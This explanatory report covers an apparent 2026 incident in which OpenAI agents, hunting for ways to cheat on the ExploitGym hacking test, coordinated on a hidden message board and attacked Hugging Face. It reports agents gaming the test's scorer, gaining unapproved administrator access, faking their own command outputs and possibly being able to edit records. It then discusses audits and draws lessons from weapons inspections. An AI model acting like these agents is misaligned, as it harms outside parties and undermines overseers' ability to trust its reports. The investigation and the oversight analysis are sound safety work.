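OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Researchers had to rely mostly on text the agents left behind to work out what happened.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped the company check its own findings. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

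The researchers had three sources of evidence:

- **A message board.** OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a shared place to leave messages. OpenAI supplied a copy with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.
- **About 1,300 transcripts.** Each one recorded a single agent's actions and its chain of thought, and many were millions of tokens long.
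- **Interviews.** Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions about the agents and about how the company had put the data together.

OpenAI got the count of about 1,200 agents by searching its ExploitGym transcripts for the board's address, which appeared in 1,196 of them. The count of about 700 attackers is less certain because deciding whether an agent had worked on the attack takes judgement. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag the agents that had.

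Putting events in order was harder, because the transcripts didn't give a time for each action. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

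The researchers also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could identify the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

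OpenAI then supplied the larger set for the third visit, and the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts. METR concludes that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That slightly overstates the evidence, since one miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The improvement is still clear, and it happened because the researchers could compare two separate records of the same events.

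The researchers also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled scoring as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

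The researchers could not have read everything themselves in six days, so they relied on Sol to read transcripts. This is the investigation's most awkward weakness, because some of the attacking agents were copies of Sol. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

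Some of the records may also be false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the output of their own commands. The fakes the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. Before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could have edited old messages, though METR thinks this is unlikely. Tamper-evident logs kept outside that system would have shown whether they did.

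### What the logs showed about an unreleased model

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, which it calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". It attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. OpenAI told the researchers that HPIM was a research model not intended for production. According to Transformer, the company had earlier described the unreleased model in the attack as "pre-release" and more capable than Sol. If both descriptions refer to HPIM, they are somewhat inconsistent, because "pre-release" suggests that OpenAI planned to release the model.

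The public learned from the incident that copies of this model could pursue a joint project for days and break into another company's systems. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. Part of the capability gain therefore came from the number of agents and their ability to share results, an arrangement OpenAI hadn't intended.

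The logs are much weaker evidence that HPIM was better than Sol. The 95% share depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, which the report doesn't give. The researchers also couldn't run the two models on the same tasks, because OpenAI had shut HPIM down and blocked access to it, even for its own staff. Persistence may also be partly a matter of inclination, so Sol might have been able to do the same things but given up sooner.

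A separate incident, in which an unreleased model posted benchmark results publicly, provides a better comparison. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that this model took about an hour to find a weakness that let it post the results, whereas earlier models had failed and given up. Because the earlier models had faced much the same obstacle, this is close to a before-and-after capability test, although one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

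### Whether the logs could have given a warning

OpenAI had relevant records long before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents were using improvised message boards during training | About two months |
| 26 June | A model gained administrator access to an internal system, for the first time by OpenAI's account | 15 days |
| Evening of 8 July | An agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others joined within hours | Two and a half days |
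| 11 July | The agents' attack on Hugging Face took off | – |

The 26 June event would probably have been the easiest to catch. A model had obtained permissions that presumably nobody had approved. If the system logged the change, a routine comparison of permissions with approvals would have revealed it without anyone reading the model's reasoning. The change would also have been a sign of the model's ability, since the model had got past a barrier meant to stop it.

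Reading the transcripts would have taken more work. The search that later found 1,196 of them relied on the board's address, which nobody knew to look for at the time, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The researchers' $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, so reading 20,000 transcripts at that rate would cost about $6 million. But the researchers went through their transcripts a dozen times, looking for something different each time. A single pass for signs of new abilities would cost much less, and OpenAI could afford it.

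ExploitGym is a capability test, but its scores could be misleading because the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours. They held back mainly because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so a score above about 70% would have suggested cheating rather than exceptional skill.

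Someone who read the logs for misconduct could very likely have raised an alarm before 11 July. Finding a capability gain would also have required comparing the new model's behavior with that of older models facing the same obstacles. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI had that job.

### A pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood were also testing a different kind of review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them.

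In the pilot, the reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Reviewers who use monitoring records to detect capability gains also need to know what the monitors miss.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. By contrast, the Hugging Face report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Readers of the pilot's summary have no such assurance, although the reviewers said they expected more openness in future.

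### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside reviewers, called *embedded evaluators*, work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's version would let them observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

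Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Details of Faculty's access and reporting were still under discussion at the time. Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do the job well, but it doesn't meet that condition because Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

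OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms of all four:

| Reviewer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems; two public reports |
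| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and results; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes some lessons |

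This is substantial access, but less than an employee has. The reviewers can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but got a single training run to examine, though it may also do a second review of OpenAI's monitoring.

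Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the September promise. One recalled asking colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when it had already promised much more. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They are not neutral, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how such reviews work. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so access may still widen.

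### Trade secrets and independence

The companies' main worry is that a reviewer could carry valuable information to a rival. Reuters reports that they discussed having staff watch reviewers at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable because a few organisations review most of the leading developers, and a reviewer who has seen how one company trains its best model will still know it when reviewing another.

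The companies' requests went further than that, however. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty will need its permission to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. Evaluators can normally say whether it made major redactions, according to OpenAI, but the summer pilot was evidently an exception.

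More than 200 researchers have signed the letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The case for these conditions holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because a reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften a report without being asked. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions.

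One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the Hugging Face report should not be called independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it. That seems too harsh, since the researchers found a serious gap in OpenAI's data and OpenAI filled it, though it was free to refuse.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The main limitation is that Apollo can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

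A compromise is harder to find for capability gains, because the finding is often itself the secret. A reviewer can describe a model's misbehaviour without explaining how the company trained it, but competitors would want to know that a new training method had made a model much better. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used HPIM, and some figures on the data. Those details might well have helped readers judge how far the model was ahead of Sol.

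### Whose job is it to find a capability gain?

None of OpenAI's four agreements assigns anyone to look for undisclosed capability gains. They cover misbehaviour, the tests and monitoring that should catch it, and the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. A reviewer checking those claims may miss a gain the company hasn't disclosed. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not find one either, because they check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

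METR tests capabilities in other work. It assessed how much Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and said its summary didn't cover the model's alignment. But that review covered one named model that ordinary customers can use. Reviewers looking for undisclosed gains would first have to ask which models and set-ups the company has, then test the strongest against the best public system.

The closest example so far is a pilot in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, and to do that it had to learn which models were the strongest. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, which included the first weeks of wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic. So METR may have known about that model weeks before the public did,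 but it didn't publish its report until May.

The new embedded reviewers could easily end up in the same position. METR will see saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts of what each version did, and would almost certainly notice a large improvement. Transluce will see unreleased models but can't publish results about those that stay internal. A contract could let reviewers tell a regulator, in confidence, that a developer's best internal model had become much more capable than its public ones, and when that happened, without revealing anything about training methods.

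## How weapons inspectors reconstructed hidden programmes from records

Weapons inspectors have long experience of working out what an organisation did in secret. In the 1990s, they examined the nuclear programmes of South Africa and North Korea and the biological weapons programme of Iraq, using whatever records and physical traces they could get. South Africa helped them a great deal, while North Korea and Iraq hid things.

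The inspectors' basic tool is the *material balance*, on which compute accounting is modelled. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from 0.7% to about 3% for reactor fuel or 93% for a bomb. The leftover waste contains less uranium-235 than the uranium that went in. The atoms have to go somewhere, so:

missing uranium-235 = amount in feed − amount in product − amount in waste

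If every measurement were perfect and nobody had removed anything, the answer would be zero.

Inspectors want to know whether a state's declaration is *correct* (everything in it is true) and *complete* (it omits nothing it should cover).

### South Africa's plant records

In September 1991, South Africa signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. South Africa declared its stock of nuclear material the next month, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that nothing was missing. According to VERTIC (2021), a non-profit that works on arms control verification, that check is the only practical attempt so far to verify how much material an enrichment programme produced outside international inspection.

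The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first round of work. South Africa initially offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its highly enriched uranium. The inspectors wanted more, and obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity use since 1980 and South Africa's own yearly figures for missing material. Inspection agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors sampled them at random and looked more closely at periods when output had fluctuated. The electricity data, the logs of which machines were running, and the registers of feed and product were consistent.

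The uranium-235 balance did not come out at zero, however, probably because of errors in measuring the waste. The plant's managers had carefully measured the valuable enriched uranium but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the waste, which they considered nearly worthless. Even a small error in those measurements matters because there is so much waste. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, calculates that making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 1,000 kilograms of waste containing 0.2% uranium-235. If the true figure were 0.25%, the plant's records would show half a kilogram of uranium-235 as missing, a tenth of the amount in the product, when it was actually in the waste.

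The inspectors therefore also estimated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's plant could have made. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US government laboratory, one of them says he reconstructed 15 years of operation from the records, estimated the losses, and calculated how much the plant could reasonably have produced. He didn't know what South Africa had declared until he had finished. This was a sensible precaution, since someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they reach it.

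By September 1993, the inspectors had made four more visits and examined many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The inspectors relied on the people who had run the plant for much of this work, because the plant had lost uranium through chemical reactions peculiar to its design. The inspector says that without their cooperation "we would've had no chance".

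South Africa had not told the inspectors everything when they asked in 1992 to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. They found a corrugated metal building and were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and reported no evidence of a nuclear test there. In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. It had completed six and made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh, and in the 1970s it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests.

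Yet the 1991 declaration seems to have been accurate. South Africa had removed the uranium from its weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian authority by 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement took effect. The agreement required South Africa to list its nuclear material but not to explain how it had used that material before. A declaration can therefore be correct and complete without revealing a past weapons programme, the fact outsiders would most like to know.

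After South Africa's announcement, the inspectors audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium to and from the weapons programme and concluded that all of it had come back. They also compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books for each device. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the programme's staff thought of it as ordinary metal. South Africa had also destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement.

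The inspectors wanted the rest of the records destroyed too, after three months in which they could still ask questions. The records were the best evidence of what the programme had done, but they could also be used to repeat it. "To have these records, you are ready to do it all over again," one inspector told PNNL.

Even with this much help, verification was slow. Minty, South Africa's governor at the IAEA, pointed out that the agency took nearly 18 years to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

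### Evidence in a reactor's graphite

South Africa's records were useful because they had probably not been falsified. Fetter asks what inspectors could do with false records, since people who know a plant well could invent a consistent false history. For example, 1,000 kilograms of waste could come from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, so a state could make the weapons-grade uranium and record it as reactor fuel. Experts can often date a paper record by its ink and fibres, but Fetter warned in 1993 that newer records were probably computer files, which someone could alter easily and without detection.

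He therefore proposed *nuclear archaeology*, which uses physical traces in the plants to check what a state says it produced. The best-developed version works on reactors built around a large block of graphite. The uranium fuel sits in channels through the block and releases neutrons as it splits. Some neutrons turn another isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium, at a rate of about one gram per day for each megawatt of the reactor's power. Others hit traces of calcium and nickel in the graphite, turning a few of those atoms into calcium-41 and nickel-59.

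Operators replace the fuel, but the graphite stays for the reactor's whole life. Calcium-41 and nickel-59 decay so slowly that almost all of the atoms are still there decades later. The fraction of the original atoms that has changed therefore gives the total number of neutrons that passed through:

fraction changed ≈ chance of capture × total neutrons per unit area

Each isotope has a known chance of capturing a neutron, so inspectors can calculate the neutron total at any point in the block from the isotope fraction there. They drill samples from several parts of the block, measure the fraction in each, and use a computer model of the reactor to convert the neutron totals into the amount of plutonium produced. If the result is well above the declared amount, the operating records are wrong or incomplete.

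Measuring carbon-14 in a reactor's graphite cannot give an accurate estimate, because neutrons make carbon-14 from nitrogen as well as from carbon. Just 8 parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite itself does, and the amount of nitrogen changes over the reactor's life.

Later researchers turned to the isotope ratios of impurities already in the graphite. *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (Gerlach, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) builds on a 1994 experiment that tested the principle. Boron, for example, has two natural isotopes, and one absorbs neutrons far more readily than the other, so the ratio between them changes steadily as the reactor runs. The inspector doesn't need to know how much boron the graphite contained at the start.

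Fetter puts the error in the final plutonium estimate at about 10%. The laboratory measurements are accurate to a few percent, and most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the reactor's design, its operating history and the computer model. He also assumes that the state has supplied details of the reactor's design and operation. The graphite check therefore depends partly on the records it is used to test, although a false history would have to match samples from all over the reactor.

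Whether a 10% error is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium. For a reactor that made 30 kilograms, a 10% error is 3 kilograms, less than half a bomb. For a superpower that made 30 tonnes, it is 3 tonnes, or about 375 bombs. Likewise, the same percentage gap mattered far more in the larger of the two chip fleets described earlier.

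Nuclear archaeology has other limits. Some reactors, mainly those that use heavy water instead of graphite, can make either plutonium or tritium, another bomb ingredient, and the neutron total doesn't show which. Enrichment plants leave a weaker trace. Making weapons-grade uranium instead of reactor fuel changes the proportion of a rare isotope, uranium-234, in the waste by 10–12%, but this proportion can vary by more than 10% between sources of natural uranium. Sharp's *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* finds that the waste can still show which kind of product a plant made, but that estimating the amount is harder. Inspectors also can only take samples from plants they know about.

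### North Korea's two declarations

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had *reprocessed* used reactor fuel (separated out the plutonium) in a single campaign. Samples that inspectors took from its equipment contradicted this.

The americium in a plutonium sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium, so any that is present has built up since then. Residues from a single reprocessing campaign should all be about the same age, but the North Korean residues were not. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) says the investigations revealed that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced.

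The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but they couldn't establish whether it had hidden a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. Traces on equipment can show when a reprocessing campaign took place, but not how much plutonium it produced.

In 2008, North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records for its reactor and reprocessing plant. A log showing that a reactor ran at 20 megawatts for 300 days, for example, implies about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and an analyst could check that figure against the records of fuel loaded and removed. Inventing thousands of pages without a contradiction would be difficult, but North Korea had had 16 years since the first dispute to do it. To test the records properly, inspectors would have needed samples of the reactor's graphite and of the reprocessing waste.

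The larger gap was in what the records covered. North Korea's declaration that year, which reportedly put its plutonium at about 31 kilograms, left out its weapons and uranium enrichment. Even an honest account of the reactor would not have helped inspectors find a bomb made from enriched uranium.

### Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium

The United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The biological programme was hard to find. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM, describes it as Iraq's most covert programme and estimates that it cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for chemical weapons.

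UNSCOM tried to account for the *growth medium* Iraq had bought abroad, which is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. A material balance of the bacteria themselves was impossible, because bacteria multiply and a single vial could supply a whole programme.

Iraq claimed to have had only a small research programme with ten staff. It admitted importing the medium but attributed the purchase to a mistake in ordering supplies for hospitals. UNSCOM (1995) gives the figures that make this implausible:

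| Growth medium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | 39 |
| Found in storage | 22 |
| Missing | 17 |
| The most that hospitals would have used before it expired | 1 |
| Missing without a plausible civilian use | 16 |

Iraq said that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the medium was guaranteed for at most five years, which gives the 1 tonne. That estimate is generous, because the health ministry was also buying its own supplies. At the hospitals' rate of use, Iraq had bought enough to last 195 years.

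Other details suggested that the medium wasn't meant for hospitals. Hospitals normally buy it in packages of up to a kilogram, since it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and didn't include the types that hospitals used most. Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed it, together with all the paperwork. It had apparently sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced documents showing that a health ministry store had received the medium, but later admitted having "recreated" them.

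Iraq could forge its own papers but not those of the companies that sold it bacterial growth medium. In December 1994, UNSCOM wrote to several governments to ask about these sales. The news agency JTA reported that, according to intelligence experts, Israel supplied copies of documents on the sale of 10 tons by Oxoid, a British company.

In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the growth medium to make biological weapons. The conclusion was cautious because the balance showed that medium was missing but not what had been grown in it. On 1 July, Iraq admitted making biological agents for offensive use. The evidence about the medium was probably a major reason, but UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) suggests that sanctions were another, because Iraq had offered to discuss the biological programme once it saw a prospect of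 relief from them.

Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM strongly suspected that in its next declaration, on 4 August, Iraq had adjusted the figures for agent production and growth medium use to explain the missing 17 tonnes. Iraq could do this because it knew the size of the gap. The South African inspector worked without knowing the declared figure, and it might likewise help if an operator had to submit its account without knowing what the inspectors had found.

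Three days later, General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Iraq for Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for hiding information and, on 17 August, admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August, it directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that it said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the chairman's team found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, mostly about the nuclear programme. Iraq had claimed to have destroyed all such records.

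UNSCOM had therefore uncovered the production of agents through the growth medium, but it learned of the weapons only after a defection. It doubted that the boxes held everything, because they contained nothing from the headquarters of the state body that ran the programmes.

The new information showed how Iraq had deceived inspectors about other weapons. It had declared destroying 89 missiles in 1991, but the true number was 83. Iraq had claimed the extra six to hide missile tests and its own production of engines. An account can therefore balance because someone chose false entries to make it balance. In its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years, and that its earlier favourable conclusions had generally rested on taking declarations at face value. It still couldn't produce a balance for biological weapons, because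 it had no reliable figure for either side.

Inspectors and governments can also mistake gaps in records for hidden weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without the required UN supervision, so it couldn't easily prove that they were gone. When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC took UNSCOM's unresolved balances as one of its starting points. American intelligence agencies also cited them before the 2003 war. According to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, a section of a later US Senate report, the agencies noted that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles. The gaps in Iraq's accounts came at least partly from bad records and unsupervised destruction.

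### Why completeness is harder to check

An inspector can check that a declaration is correct by visiting each place on the list and counting or weighing what is there, but this can't reveal anything that isn't on the list. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear research sites. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Iraq was meanwhile running a large covert weapons programme, some of it near those sites.

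Inspectors need evidence from outside a declaration to check whether it is complete. In South Africa, they used the enrichment plant's capacity, which limited how much enriched uranium could exist. In North Korea, they used the age of the residues, and in Iraq, sellers' invoices and then a defector's information. Each kind of evidence could reveal only certain omissions. The capacity calculation, for example, would have missed uranium enriched at a second plant.

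In 1992 the IAEA was careful to report only that it had "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than reporting that the inventory was complete. The strength of such a finding depends on how likely the inspectors were to notice an omission. The finding was fairly strong for uranium production, where they had thousands of records, but it was worth very little for the history of the weapons programme, as the visit to Vastrap showed.

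The burden of proof in the UNSCOM inspections was also on Iraq. In August 1998, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled access to the most important information and had a duty to disclose it. Most AI laws put regulators in a weaker position, because a developer must file certain reports but doesn't have to show that they cover every model it has.

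### How well the comparison with AI holds

Material balances work for uranium because it can't be copied. A kilogram diverted to a bomb is no longer in the store, and if it isn't in the product or the waste either, inspectors can tell that it is missing. A developer can copy a model any number of times without using it up, and can delete the copies afterwards. Capability therefore has no fixed total to check against, so an inspector can't calculate how much is missing.

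Nuclear inspectors can take a useful sample from a reactor's graphite even if they arrive decades late, but AI capability leaves no comparable residue. A chip that spent last month training a frontier model probably looks the same as one that spent it answering customers' questions. Power readings can distinguish the two, but only if somebody recorded them at the time.

Computation is the nearest equivalent to fissile material, because a set of chips can do only so much of it in a month and a job that uses chip-hours leaves fewer for other jobs. But computation converts to capability much less reliably than reactor power converts to plutonium. A megawatt-day yields about a gram of plutonium almost regardless of who runs the reactor, while language models vary widely in how much computation they need to reach the same score. Unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh at any time, chip-hours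 can't be stored, so inspectors can't go back and measure what a cluster did in March.

The growth medium in Iraq is in some ways a closer comparison to AI compute than uranium is. Bacteria, like AI models, can be copied, so UNSCOM counted the medium needed to grow them. The medium had legitimate uses, and how much agent it yielded depended on the skill of the people using it. The outside companies that sold it kept their own records, as chipmakers and cloud providers do.

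The argument against Iraq was strong because hospitals need so little growth medium. AI developers have no similar limit on how many chips they can legitimately use. A developer with far more chips than it needs to serve its customers can say, usually truthfully, that it uses the rest for experiments. A surplus of chips is therefore much weaker evidence than a surplus of growth medium, unless the developer has declared a specific and limited purpose for the chips.

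Developers can create some of the missing traces deliberately. The daily hashes described earlier would expose later changes to a log, but unlike graphite, they can't show what happened. Saved model checkpoints are better evidence because an inspector can run one and test what it can do, which is more direct than estimating plutonium from calcium. But the developer can delete a checkpoint at any time, and an inspector who doesn't know it existed won't notice that it is gone.

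A rule requiring developers to keep checkpoints, logs and approvals for several years would address part of this. Inspectors in South Africa succeeded largely because the plant had kept far more than the required five years of records. But a stored checkpoint is the model itself, so it could be stolen, and theft would be most dangerous for the most capable models. The inspectors in South Africa faced a similar conflict between evidence and security, and resolved it by setting a date for destroying the archive. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly test a checkpoint, record the results, and then let the developer delete it.

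## Secret bombing, doping tests and an aircraft approval reconstructed from records

Investigators have also reconstructed hidden changes from the everyday records of an air force, a drug-testing laboratory and an aircraft maker. The air force filed false reports from the start. At the laboratory, someone altered true records years later. The aircraft maker's safety documents described a system its engineers had since changed.

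### Two sets of books in Cambodia

For 14 months in 1969 and 1970, American B-52 bombers attacked suspected North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* puts the total at more than 100,000 tons of bombs in 3,630 missions, or about 28 tons per mission. The government hid the raids from Congress and the American public.

Major Hal Knight supervised radar crews in South Vietnam and helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* and UPI's *Pentagon admits false reports covered up secret bombings* (1973) describe the procedure he later revealed:

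1. A courier from the American headquarters in Saigon brought Knight the real coordinates by hand.
2. The pilots received these coordinates and bombed Cambodia.
3. Knight turned in documents showing that the planes had hit targets inside South Vietnam, and the false locations went into the Pentagon's computers.
4. Knight burned the papers that showed the real targets.

Part of the cover story was true. A planning memo quoted by Time recommended sending 41 B-52s into Cambodia while others bombed the cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos. Officials could then describe real raids if journalists asked.

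Checking totals would probably not have exposed the scheme. The ordinary records listed the secret flights under a false location, so the numbers of aircraft and bombs could still add up. Weapons inspectors use material balances to detect missing material, but nothing was missing here. An auditor would have needed evidence of where the planes went, such as the radar crews' papers, which Knight was burning.

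The Senate Armed Services Committee opened hearings on 16 July 1973. After Knight testified that day, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger acknowledged the raids, and the Pentagon said that commanders had covered up the evidence on orders from their civilian superiors. The hearings lasted until 9 August, and the committee published them as the 512-page *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973).

Knight could describe the falsification but could not say who had ordered it. Melvin Laird, who had been defense secretary during the raids, said he had authorised only a special reporting procedure, not false reports. According to Time, the planning memo was the closest the committee had come in a month to finding out who was responsible. Laird's distinction makes some sense, because armed forces often have good reasons to restrict a record to a few people. But the false entries went into the system that everyone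 else relied on, and most of those people didn't know a second set of records existed.

Historians later found that even the corrected account started too late. In 2000, the American government released digitised records of its bombing in Southeast Asia. Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan used them in *Bombs over Cambodia* (2006) and found sorties over Cambodia from October 1965, more than three years before the B-52 raids began. They calculated that the United States had dropped about 2.76 million tons of bombs there by August 1973, roughly five times the accepted figure.

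They later reduced that total to about 500,000 tons. The error seems to have been in the bomb loads recorded in the database rather than in the number of flights. The original figures covered 230,516 sorties:

2,756,941 tons ÷ 230,516 sorties ≈ 12 tons per sortie

An average of 12 tons per sortie is suspiciously high because, although a B-52 carried more than that, much smaller aircraft flew many of the sorties. The revised total implies an average of about 2 tons. The correction doesn't affect the earlier start date, which doesn't depend on the bomb loads.

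People can make the same kind of mistake with a compute log. The scheduler line for the imaginary model b7 lists 1,250 machines with eight chips each. Someone who mistook the machines for chips would underestimate the training run's compute by a factor of eight, even if no one had falsified the log. A one-minute check can catch such errors: divide a total by the number of jobs or machines and see whether the answer is physically reasonable.

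As with the double reporting, a developer's compute account could balance and still be false. If the developer recorded a secret training run as customer inference, the total chip-hours would still match. An inspector would need evidence of what the chips were doing, such as power readings or traffic to and from customers.

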